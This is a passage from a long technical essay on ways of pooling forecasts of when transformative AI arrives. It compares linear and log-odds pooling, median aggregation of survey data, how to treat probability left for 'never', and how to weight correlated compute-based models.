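In Epoch's own numbers, the weights affect the pooled probabilities more than the pooling rule does, although Epoch commented that the timelines were sensitive to the weights "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", mainly for the explicit models. With the linear pool, the eight respondents' weights give probabilities for 2050 from 16% to 41%, mostly because their weights on biological anchors range from 0.14 to 0.83. Switching from the linear pool to the odds pool, with the average weights, lowers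 the probability from 29% to 24%. For 2100, the respondents' weights give 33% to 69%, while both rules give 51% with the average weights.

The comment might still be true of the median or the far tail, which depend on the full curves. As a rough check, we can assume that under each model, AI has the same chance of arriving in every year from 2020 if it has not already arrived, and that this chance matches the model's figure for 2100.

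| Rule and weights | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, average weights | 2097 | about 2580 |
| Odds pool, average weights | 2098 | about 2240 |
| Quantile averaging, average weights | about 2156 | about 2470 |
| Linear pool, respondent most in favour of biological anchors | 2065 | about 2240 |
| Linear pool, respondent least in favour of it | 2190 | about 2770 |

The rule now makes a large difference. The odds pool brings the 90th percentile forward by more than three centuries, and quantile averaging delays the median by about 60 years because it averages in the very late medians of the other models. But the weights still move both the median and the 90th percentile further than the rule does. These curves are simpler than Epoch's gamma curves, which have longer tails, so the exact dates mean little. The finding that the weights matter more than the rule is more robust,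 at least for models that disagree this much.

### Median aggregation and the survey of AI researchers

With many forecasts, an analyst can take the median instead of the mean. The vertical version takes the middle probability at each date, and the horizontal version takes the middle date at each probability.

In the earlier example with three models, the fast model has the highest cumulative probability from year 2 onwards. From year 10, the middle model has the second highest, so the median curve follows it, with a median of 20 years and a 90th percentile of 26.4 years. The linear pool's 90th percentile is 35.3 years. The slow model's late tail doesn't affect the median curve, because the slow model has the lowest cumulative probability at those dates.

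For an odd number of models, taking the median of their probabilities at each date (the vertical median) gives the same curve as taking the median of their dates at each probability (the horizontal median). With 2m + 1 models, the median date for probability u is no later than t exactly when at least m + 1 models have reached u by t, which is also exactly when the median probability at t is at least u. Taylor and Meng prove that taking the median along any sloping line gives the same curve too, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* gives conditions under which the vertical and horizontal medians agree. For an even number of models, the median is the average of the middle two values, so the two directions can give different curves. In the two-model example, the vertical median is the linear pool, with a median of 14.6 years, and the horizontal median is the quantile average, with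 a median of 20 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, chose median aggregation because of this property when he reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. He suspected that the two versions always agree but had no proof. They can disagree when the number of forecasts is even, but this matters little in a large survey, where the middle two answers are almost identical.

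The survey asked for the date when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date when machines could do the same for every occupation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. A gamma curve was fitted to each person's three answers, and the curves were averaged vertically, which is a linear pool with equal weights. The resulting medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

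Adamczewski made three changes that affect his headline curve. He replaced the mean with the median, replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three answers, and merged the two milestones into a single forecast that weights them equally.

| Version | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
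| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the 26-year delay in the table's median, from 2047 to 2073, comes from merging the milestones, and the effect of changing the pooling rule can be estimated separately. If Adamczewski had merged the milestones and kept the mean, the result would be the average of the first two curves. By 2048, the tasks curve is at about 50% and the occupations curve is just below 20%, so their average is about 35%, while his median curve is at 20%. By 2103, the average is about 62%, using straight lines between the published points, and his curve is at 80%. Near 2073, the average is about 47%, close to his 50%.

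Using the median hardly changed the central date but narrowed the forecast, lowering the early probabilities by about 15 points and raising the late ones by a little more. The flexible curves contributed almost nothing to this narrowing, since Adamczewski found that the choice of curve barely changed the pooled result.

The raw answers show the same early effect without any curve fitting or merging. They come from the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years:

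| Milestone and horizon | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| All tasks, within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| All tasks, within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| All occupations, within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| All occupations, within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| All occupations, within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

For the early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority gives high ones, which raises the mean but not the median. Adamczewski found that on the occupations question, opinion for 2080 and 2100 splits into one group near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500 the early pattern has reversed, with a majority nearly certain that full automation will have arrived and a minority of doubters keeping the mean well below the median. The linear pool therefore gives a real chance of a very late date, which the median leaves out.

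Whether the median is an improvement depends on whether the outliers know something the other forecasters don't, and Adamczewski rated his own confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". Medians are nevertheless common in reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. A linear pool of the same experts' forecasts could reach 50% in a different year.

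Adamczewski also tried the other rules and found most of them unusable on these data. Averaging the years failed because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median answer was 70 years.

The odds pool failed because of the veto. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and many respondents had themselves answered 0% or 100%. On his merged curves, a quarter of the respondents gave less than 1% by 2048, and a quarter gave practically 100% by 2103. More exact arithmetic could fix the problem for a curve that only comes close to 1, but not for an answer of exactly 100%.

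He could still apply the odds pool after clipping, and he tried several limits. With limits of 10% and 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean of the probabilities for both milestones. To see how this can happen, suppose five respondents give 0%, 0%, 20%, 60% and 100%, which average 36%.

| Clipping limits | Odds pool |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 34.6% |
| 1% and 99% | 24.7% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 17.1% |

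The limits of 10% and 90% keep all the log-odds in the range where the two kinds of averaging nearly agree.

Adamczewski therefore describes the mean as roughly equivalent to an odds pool in which every forecast is clipped to between 10% and 90%. He considers clipping at those limits an extreme distrust of the forecasts, because the survey explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. But he rejected the clipped odds pool for his headline result, because the limits are subjective and change the answer so much.

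The survey's forecasts have since changed. In the newest wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the 50% date is 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This 56-year gap between two nearly equivalent questions is larger than any difference in the 50% date between using the mean and using the median in Adamczewski's reanalysis.

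## Forecasts that give some chance to "never"

In the two-model example, AI is certain to arrive eventually. The compute forecasts, which date from 2020 to 2023, leave some probability that it has not arrived by 2100. This probability is 22% in biological anchors, 20% in the Direct Approach and 11% in the compute-centric model. The pooling rules treat it very differently. If two forecasts each leave 10%, linear pooling also leaves 10%, but logarithmic pooling can leave 27%.

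### What the missing probability stands for

If a curve reaches only 80% by 2100, the other 20% can mean that AI arrives after 2100 or never arrives. It can also cover cases where the model's assumptions fail, so the model gives no information about the date.

Several models in Epoch AI's review of timelines clearly forecast late arrival rather than no arrival. The phase-transitions model gives a 21% chance of arrival by 2100 and reaches 90% only after 3100. Epoch thought such dates mostly correspond to futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

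The chance that a model's assumptions are wrong is easier to overlook. Epoch AI justified its linear pool by writing the probability of AI as a sum with one term per model. Each term is the chance that the model's assumptions are right multiplied by the chance of AI if they are. The weights add up to 1, so the sum has no term for the case in which every model's assumptions are wrong. An analyst who gives that case 10% of the weight also has to guess how likely AI is in it. The linear pool of the three compute forecasts gives a 58% chance of AI by 2050. With the extra term, it gives between 52% (if AI cannot arrive by 2050 in that case) and 62% (if it certainly does).

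### What the compute models leave out

Cotra gave several reasons for keeping a reserve of only 10% for requirements larger than her six hypotheses predict:

- Machine learning had already made substantial progress on skills that natural selection favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less compute than evolution used. By her estimate, the brains of our ancestors together performed about 3×10²⁴ FLOP per second, so AlphaStar's whole training run of 10²³ FLOP equals a small fraction of one second of evolution.
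- Developers could improve on natural selection, for example with smaller populations and less noisy measures of success.
- The evolution hypothesis allows for training runs almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Few experts have thought about runs of that size, so she doubted that they could confidently say one would fail.

She thought a reserve of 25% was defensible but did not see how 50% could be. With a 25% reserve and the other weights reduced in proportion, her probability of arrival by 2050 would fall from 47% to 39%, and by 2100 from 78% to 65%. Her median would move from 2052 to around 2070.

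Cotra assumed, somewhat conservatively, that requirements this large rule out arrival before 2100, so the reserve accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points her forecast leaves after that date. The other 12 come from requirements within the six hypotheses that are still unaffordable by then. The faster growth of effective compute that Astral Codex Ten reported makes more of those requirements affordable and so reduces the 12 points, but it doesn't affect the reserve.

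The reserve also assumes that developers have all the data and training environments they need. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Cotra said shortages of either might make AI come later than her model predicts. She thought errors of this kind, in either direction, were probably smaller than the uncertainty already in the model.

The 20% in the Direct Approach is the share of simulation runs in which affordable compute is still below the requirement in 2100. This share depends heavily on the growth inputs. In Hadshar's experiment, it rose to 26% with the experts' inputs and 34% with the superforecasters'. The compute requirement stayed the same, so the increase reflects slower growth, not doubt about whether AI is possible.

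The 11% in Davidson's compute-centric model is the chance that full automation has not happened by 2100. None of the three remainders is an estimate of the chance that AI will never arrive, so an analyst who pools them as probabilities of "never" is adding an assumption.

### Unequal never masses

Suppose two equally weighted models give "never" probabilities of 20% and 0.1%. Linear and logarithmic pooling can each be applied to the probability that AI ever arrives, which is 80% in the first model and 99.9% in the second.

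The linear pool averages the two chances of "never", giving (20% + 0.1%)/2 ≈ 10%. The odds pool takes the geometric mean of the odds of arrival, which are 80/20 = 4 and 99.9/0.1 = 999. That mean is √(4 × 999) ≈ 63.2, so the pooled chance of "never" is 1/64.2 ≈ 1.6%.

| Never mass, model A | Never mass, model B | Linear pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
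| 20% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Once model B's probability of "never" is below 1%, lowering it further barely changes the linear pool, but each tenfold cut lowers the odds pool's figure by a factor of about three. If model B's probability is exactly 0, the odds pool's is also 0, whatever the weights, because of the veto described earlier.

The zero probability of "never" is often a side effect of fitting a gamma curve to a few published dates. One solution is to take the probability of "never" from the models that estimate it, and to use the other model only for the dates if AI arrives. In the last row of the table, this gives "never" a probability of 20% under every rule.

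Quantile averaging gives 20% in all of these examples. At each probability, it needs a date from every model, and model A has none above 80%, so the pooled curve stops there. In general, the pooled probability of "never" equals the highest that any model gives, even if that model has a weight of 1%. If any model gives "never" more than 50%, the pooled forecast has no median.

The same problem can affect repeated runs of a single model. Hadshar averaged the Direct Approach's median over five runs, a small example of quantile averaging. Three of the roughly 50 runs overall gave a median after 2100, and she excluded them as probable glitches after consulting Epoch. If one of them had been genuine, the medians in its group of five could not have been averaged, though the group's probabilities of arrival by 2050 or 2100 still could have been.

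### How agreement on "never" can grow

The density log pool treats "never" as one more outcome beside the dates. Suppose that both models in the two-model example give it 10% and scale their original curves down to 90%. The calculation has four steps:

1. The geometric mean of the two never masses is √(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.10.
2. The geometric means of the original densities add up to 0.296, as calculated earlier. This total is the overlap integral, which is 1 if the models give identical dates and 0 if their dates do not overlap at all.
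3. With the curves scaled down, the total for the dates is 0.90 × 0.296 ≈ 0.267.
4. All the outcomes together add up to 0.367, so after rescaling "never" gets 0.10/0.367 ≈ 27%.

The linear pool, the odds pool and quantile averaging all keep 10%.

The odds of arrival in the density log pool equal the odds of arrival in the odds pool multiplied by the overlap integral, whatever the weights and the probabilities the forecasts give to "never". In this example they are 9 × 0.296 ≈ 2.7. The overlap integral is at most 1, so the density log pool always gives "never" at least as much probability as the odds pool does. If the forecasts instead gave "never" 20% and 0.1%, the density log pool would give it 5.1% and the odds pool 1.6%.

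Greater disagreement about dates raises the probability of "never" further. If the slow model's mean moves from 30 years to 40, the overlap falls to 0.094 and "never" gets 54%. The density log pool then has no median arrival date, although both models still give a 90% chance that AI arrives.

As before, the result depends on how the analyst divides the future. With only "arrives" and "never", the log pool gives 10%. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) find a related difference between two outcomes and several in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat each probability distribution as an agent that prefers the outcomes it considers likely. They prove that a logarithmic pool cannot serve all its members better than their own distributions do when two agents disagree about a question with only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes it can, for instance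 by moving probability from outcomes the agents disagree about to one they all consider very likely.

The higher probability of "never" would be reasonable if, for example, each model were based on strong separate evidence against the other's dates, because "never" might then be the only possibility that both allowed. But the fast and slow models give different dates because they use different assumptions about requirements or growth, and disagreement over whether AI takes 10 or 30 years gives little reason to doubt that it will arrive. The 27% also depends on the widths of the two distributions, which modellers often have to guess.

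An analyst can avoid the effect by pooling in two stages. First, the odds pool combines the probabilities that AI ever arrives, giving 90%. Then the density log pool combines the dates conditional on arrival, giving the same normal distribution as before, with a mean of 11.7 years. Multiplying that curve by 0.90 gives the final forecast. This rule differs from the density log pool of all the outcomes, so the analyst should say which one they used.

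### Mixing "never" with "not by 2100"

Suppose two models have identical curves up to 2100, and both leave a 20% chance that AI does not arrive by then. Model A assigns that 20% to "never", while model B spreads it over later centuries, as a fitted gamma curve does.

| Rule, equal weights | Not by 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% | 10% |
| Odds pool | 20% | 0% |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | 20% |
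| Density log pool | 0% | 0% |

The density log pool gives arrival by 2100 a probability of 100%, because the pooled probability is zero wherever either model's is. Model B gives zero probability to "never", and model A gives zero to every date after 2100. The odds pool is correct up to 2100, but then rises towards 100% because model B's curve does.

These pools are unreliable because the two remainders may reflect the same doubt in different ways. If the sources do not separate late arrival from "never", it is safest to stop every curve at 2100 and pool a single outcome, "not by 2100". The linear pool of the three compute forecasts gives this outcome 17.7%, and the odds pool gives it 17.1%. Logarithmic pooling over three periods (before 2050, 2050 to 2100, and after 2100) also gives it 17.7%. Shorter periods would bring back some of the effect that raised 10% to 27%.

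### Medians with and without arrival

The ordinary median is unconditional, because it counts the chance that AI never arrives. The conditional median assumes that AI does arrive, so it is the date when the cumulative probability reaches half of its final level. For the forecast of 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 80% ever, the ordinary median is 2045 and the conditional median is about 2042, when the cumulative probability reaches 40%.

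For the forecasts that stop at 2100, the condition is arrival by 2100. Interpolating between the published points gives biological anchors a median of 2052 without the condition and about 2046 with it, and gives the compute-centric model a median of 2043 without it and about 2041 with it. The conditional median is earlier whenever a forecast gives non-arrival some probability and has an unconditional median.

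In the two-model example with 10% on "never" in both models, the pooled medians are as follows:

| Rule | Never mass | Unconditional median (years) | Median if AI arrives (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10% | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Odds pool | 10% | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| Density log pool | 27% | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Quantile averaging | 10% | 20.9 | 20.0 |

Giving "never" a 10% probability delays the linear pool's median by more than three years, because the median falls between the two humps, where there is little probability. The odds pool's median depends on whether the analyst removes "never" before or after pooling. Removing it from both models before pooling gives a median of 14.6 years, while removing it from the pooled forecast gives 16.5 years.

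It can matter for the linear pool too, if the models disagree about whether AI arrives. Let Aᵢ be model i's probability that AI ever arrives and Gᵢ(t) its cumulative probability by date t if AI does arrive, so that Fᵢ(t) = Aᵢ × Gᵢ(t). Dividing the linear pool by its own probability of arrival gives

G(t) = (w₁A₁G₁(t) + … + wₙAₙGₙ(t)) / (w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ)

Each model's weight in the conditional forecast is therefore its original weight times its probability of arrival, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

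Suppose the fast model gives "never" a 60% chance and the slow model gives it 0%. Multiplying each model's original weight by its probability of arrival gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the fast model and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the slow one, so the new weights are 0.2/0.7 ≈ 29% and 71%. The pooled median, conditional on arrival, is then 24.8 years. Pooling the two conditional curves with the original equal weights would give 14.6 years, about ten years too early.

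Under the mixture reading, the change in weights follows from Bayes' rule. The fast model gave AI a 40% chance of ever arriving and the slow model gave it 100%, so its arrival would be evidence for the slow model. The unconditional median is 32.5 years, later than the slow model's own median of 30, because the fast model puts 60% of its probability on "never".

### Converting a conditional median

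The Forecasting Research Institute published a median of this kind in June 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked its panel for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if that happens. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
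- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects this by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these percentages by 80% gives unconditional probabilities:

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
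|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The probability of arrival by the headline year of 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, and the unconditional median is around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their probability of arrival by 2047 is also about 40%.

The headline years are not directly comparable, because the experts' 2050 is conditional and the 2052 from biological anchors is unconditional. On an unconditional basis, the experts' median is about five years later. The events also differ, since a majority of the panel might agree that AGI exists only some time after it does.

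The conversion is approximate because the institute reported the median answer to each question separately. Consider three panelists:

| Panelist | Arrival before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives | By 2050, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' unconditional forecasts is 28.5%, because a different panelist is in the middle of each column. If panelists who consider AGI more likely also expect it sooner, the same person is in the middle of all three columns and the two figures match. This pattern is plausible for AGI, but confirming it would require the individual answers. The average unconditional forecast, which is an equal-weight linear pool, is 38.5% in this example.

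### How to report the result

A pooled forecast should include the never mass, the median if AI arrives and the unconditional probabilities by several dates. For the equal-weight linear pool of the three compute forecasts, such a report would be:

| Quantity | Linear pool of forecasts from 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Arrival by 2050 | 58% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 82% |
| No arrival by 2100 | 18% |
| Never | no estimate in the sources |
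| Median if AI arrives by 2100 | about 2040 |
| Unconditional median | 2044 to 2045 |

Probabilities of arrival by given dates are the most useful for comparing forecasts, because they are not conditional on arrival and are defined even when the unconditional median is not. The conditional median describes timing but not how likely arrival is, so it should always be reported with the probability of arrival and the cut-off year.

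The analyst should also state whether they conditioned on arrival before or after pooling. If the probability of "never" depends on a reserve like Cotra's, it helps to show the result with a larger reserve too. Increasing the reserve in biological anchors to 25% raises the probability of no arrival by 2100 from 22% to 35% in that model and from about 18% to 22% in the linear pool. In the odds pool, a second model with a probability of "never" near zero can hide most of such a change, and extremizing would shrink the rest.

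## Choosing a rule for compute-based models

For the three compute forecasts, the linear pool and the odds pool differ by less than one percentage point in both 2050 and 2100. They diverge when a model gives an extreme probability, so the choice between them still matters, and it depends on how the models are related. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, is correct if exactly one model is right, but it wastes some of the evidence if each model uses evidence that the others lack.

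### The case for averaging probabilities

Epoch AI combined models with a linear pool, treating each model's assumptions as a separate case in a mixture. It used the odds pool for personal forecasts because it saw the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the personal forecasts as "posterior-forming". A model's forecast follows only from its assumptions, while a forecaster may have read several models and already allowed for their weaknesses. For example, Cotra's 2022 update to her personal forecast gave earlier dates than her biological anchors model.

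Alex Mennen makes a similar argument in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% probability and another gives it 1%. Suppose also that one of them has used all the available information, the other has nothing useful to add, and nobody can tell which is which. The probability of the event is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The odds pool gives 3.2%, which is too low if these assumptions hold.

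Many people also favour the linear pool because it suits how they use probabilities to make decisions. Suppose that preparing for AI within five years costs $3 million and saves $100 million if AI arrives by then. One model puts the chance of that at 10% and another at 0.1%. If the two models are equally likely to be right, the expected saving is the average of $10 million and $0.1 million, or $5.05 million, so preparing is worthwhile. The odds pool gives a probability of 1.04% and an expected saving of about $1 million, too little to justify preparing. Lowering the second model's figure to one in a million barely affects the average but cuts the odds pool to 0.03%.

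This example doesn't settle which probability is correct, though. Expected value is proportional to whatever probability the analyst holds, so the argument for averaging still depends on one model being right. A reply to Mennen suggested averaging probabilities for bets and log-odds for forecasts that will be scored. Mennen answered that a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probability, which is also the probability at which they would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet. A person therefore shouldn't need one probability for betting and another for forecasting.

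The mixture argument applies to the whole arrival-date distribution, and averaging something else, such as annual chances, can give the wrong probability. Suppose one model gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and another gives it 0.1%. The models then give AI an 88% and a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years, which average to 45%. Averaging the annual chances first gives 5.05% per year, or 65% over 20 years. If one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 45%.

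### The case for averaging log-odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the odds pool as the default way to combine the considered views of several people. He cites its accuracy record and external Bayesianity, but his most intuitive argument is about experts with inside information. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider gave it 0.01% instead, that would reflect much stronger evidence against the event, and the pooled forecast should change noticeably. The linear pool only falls from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the odds pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

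One commenter on Mennen's post tested a version of this idea by simulating nested information, where the better informed of any two forecasters knows everything the other knows. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up or down as news arrives. Each forecaster reports its value at a random moment, but nobody knows when any forecaster looked. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and the advantage grew as the probability became more volatile.

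The odds pool can be more accurate than the average when one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose the probability moves from 50% to either 40% or 60%, and later to either 10% or 90%. An early forecaster reports 60%, and a late one reports 90%. The late forecaster knows everything the early one knew, so the right answer is 90%. The average is 75% and the odds pool is 78.6%. If the early report was 40%, they are 65% and 71.0%. Both rules are too moderate, but the odds pool is closer to 90% because it gives more influence to the extreme report, which here comes from the better-informed forecaster.

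Mennen at first objected that the simulated forecasters were overconfident, then withdrew the objection. His more general answer in the post is that extreme probabilities do not always reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The first expert's probability for that sequence is much more extreme, but the second expert is making the surprising claim and needs evidence for it. The odds pool gives the sequence only 0.03%.

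There are examples for either side. Another reply describes ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and one says 10%, so the average is about 1%, and buying tickets looks like a bargain. But in other cases the person who disagrees may know something. If the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, nine people might reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million, while the tenth finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus and says 10%. We can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone.

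Averaging log-odds is sometimes exactly right, although Mennen also claimed that it never is. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example. Two sources start from even odds and see independent evidence, which justifies odds of 2 to 1 for one source and 4 to 1 for the other. Multiplying these odds gives the correct combined answer, 8 to 1. If both sources are overconfident and report double the log-odds their evidence justifies, they give odds of 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Averaging the reported log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the reported odds, which gives the correct 8 to 1.

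### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each rule loses when its assumptions fail. They simulated yes-or-no questions with two sources, calculated each question's true probability from how they had generated it, and compared the rules by logarithmic score. The table gives each rule's average loss per question, in bits, relative to someone who knows the true probability.

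| How the two reports arise | Average | Odds pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, honest reports | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits means that the rule typically gave the actual outcome about 6% less probability than the best possible forecast did. In these simulations, the choice between the average and the odds pool made little difference, but multiplying the odds scored poorly whenever its assumptions failed.

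The gap between the average and the odds pool can be much larger for extreme reports. For the earlier forecasts of 1% and 82%, using the odds pool instead of the average loses 0.22 bits if one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be, which is about 100 times the loss in the first row. The simulations show what follows from each assumption, but they are not field data and can't show which assumption describes compute models.

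### How the compute models depend on one another

No formula that uses only the reported probabilities can be right in every situation. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, one card each, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately give C a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say 50% if they had the king, so C must have it, and the correct probability is 100%. An analyst therefore also needs to know where the probabilities came from.

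The compute models are not independent evidence, because all three forecast algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. Cotra's and Davidson's models also share a distribution over compute requirements and an underestimate of growth.

Multiplying the odds would also require the analyst to know the shared starting probability, or prior, so as not to count it several times. Mennen gives an example with two experts who see independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, the combined answer is 10%. If they started at 10%, it is 50%. With three models, the analyst multiplies the three odds and divides by the prior odds twice. For arrival by 2050, the product of the three compute forecasts' odds is 2.74, and the result depends heavily on the prior:

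| Shared prior for arrival by 2050 | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 34% |

None of the models gives such a prior, and their shared inputs would break the rule even if one did.

The models are also not mutually exclusive. Davidson's model uses Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and adds feedback from AI research, so they could both be right about the requirement. The Direct Approach calculates a soft upper bound, which could be correct alongside a brain-based estimate. The sum that justifies linear pooling is valid only if its cases don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

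An analyst can get closer to this by weighting assumptions instead of models. Suppose there is a 60% chance that brains are the better guide to the compute requirement and a 40% chance that text prediction is. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that AI speeds up AI research substantially, independent of the first question. There are then four cases:

| | AI speeds up research | AI does not |
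|---|---|---|
| Brain-based requirement | 42% (Davidson) | 18% (biological anchors) |
| Text-based requirement | 28% (none of the three) | 12% (Direct Approach) |

The weights are only illustrative, but none of the published forecasts covers the second most likely case in the table, so giving each model a third of the weight would leave that case out. The analyst could fill the gap by running Davidson's model with the requirement distribution from the Direct Approach. This is still a linear pool, but its cases are mutually exclusive.

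#### Near-duplicate models

When two models are nearly the same, equal weighting counts one view twice. In the two-model example, adding an exact copy of the fast model gives the fast view two thirds of the weight, and copying the slow model does the reverse. The medians, in years from the forecast date, change as follows:

| Rule | Original pair | Fast model copied | Slow model copied |
|---|---|---|---|
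| Linear pool | 14.6 | 11.9 | 23.3 |
| Odds pool | 14.6 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Density log pool | 11.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Quantile averaging | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The copy moves the linear pool's median by up to almost nine years, even though it contains no new information. The copy affects every rule, but it moves the density log pool least because the narrow fast model already dominates that pool. The same thing happens if a research group publishes a second version of its model, or if someone adapts an existing model by changing a few inputs.

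The remedy is for similar models to split one weight between them. Wang and colleagues give a standard formula for combining single-number forecasts, with weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. Suppose three models have errors of equal variance, and the errors of two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third. The formula gives the two similar models 25.6% each and the third 48.7%. If the correlation is 0.5, the weights are 28.6%, 28.6% and 42.9%.

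Analysts normally estimate these correlations from past errors, which don't exist for arrival dates, so they have to judge how similar the models are. A rough test is to treat biological anchors and Davidson's model, which are related, as nearly one model by giving each a quarter of the weight and the Direct Approach half. This raises the linear pool's probability of arrival by 2050 from 58.0% to 61.0%.

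Reweighting can't remove an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's median date has an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, combining a shared error of 6 years (from the growth trends, say) and an independent error of 8 years (√(6² + 8²) = 10). Averaging three medians reduces the standard deviation to √(36 + 64/3) ≈ 7.6 years, compared with 5.8 years if the errors were fully independent. Averaging more models can't reduce it below the shared 6 years. Correcting the growth trend in every model therefore helps more than adding a fourth model that uses the same trend.

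### Roodman's objection

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, questioned the linear pool in biological anchors. He called her approach "ecumenical" because it gives weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. He thought this was pragmatic and humble but discarded useful information. He argued that the frameworks all measure the same quantity, so the analyst should require them to agree, which in Bayesian terms means multiplying their distributions.

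Roodman noted that, oddly, when two distributions barely overlap, their product can peak between them, where neither puts much probability. For example, suppose the lifetime and evolution hypotheses are bell curves centred on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, each with an assumed standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Their product is centred on 10³⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. It gives an 80% chance that the requirement is between about 10³²·⁷ and 10³⁶·³, although the lifetime hypothesis gives less than a 1% chance that it exceeds 10³²·⁷. The linear pool would leave half of the probability near each centre.

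Commenters on the review defended Cotra by arguing that her anchors are competing hypotheses, not measurements. The first transformative system can't need both short-horizon and long-horizon training, so multiplying the two distributions has no clear meaning. Some anchors are also not complete estimates. For example, Cotra left the evolution requirement as a soft upper bound, though she could have reduced it to reflect how much more efficient human developers are than natural selection.

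The commenters are right that multiplication suits separate measurements of one quantity, not competing theories about what is being measured. For example, averaging two thermometers in the same room in the right way gives a better estimate of its temperature than either alone, but this doesn't work for two theories about which room a thermometer is in. However, Roodman wanted forecasters to ask what would reconcile the frameworks, and whether the answer pointed to a single better one, rather than multiply the anchors mechanically.

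His own attempt combined two levels of training in one model. The lower level is the training of a single neural network, which corresponds to learning over an animal's lifetime. The upper level is the search for a good design, which AI researchers carry out by experiment and evolution carried out by natural selection. Each complete training run counts as one step of the search. In this model, the lifetime and evolution anchors describe different parts of the same process instead of being competing estimates.

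When two of the three compute models give different requirements, as biological anchors and the Direct Approach may, the analyst should find the assumption responsible before pooling them. Some disagreements will disappear once both models use the same growth data. The rest are better suited to a linear pool, because the analyst can name the assumptions behind them.

### Accuracy records

Most evidence on which pooling rule is more accurate comes from yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and similar subjects. These tests need a score that uses the probabilities themselves. As Tammet and colleagues point out, the average and the odds pool of two equally weighted forecasts are above 50% in exactly the same cases, so counting correct calls gives both the same result.

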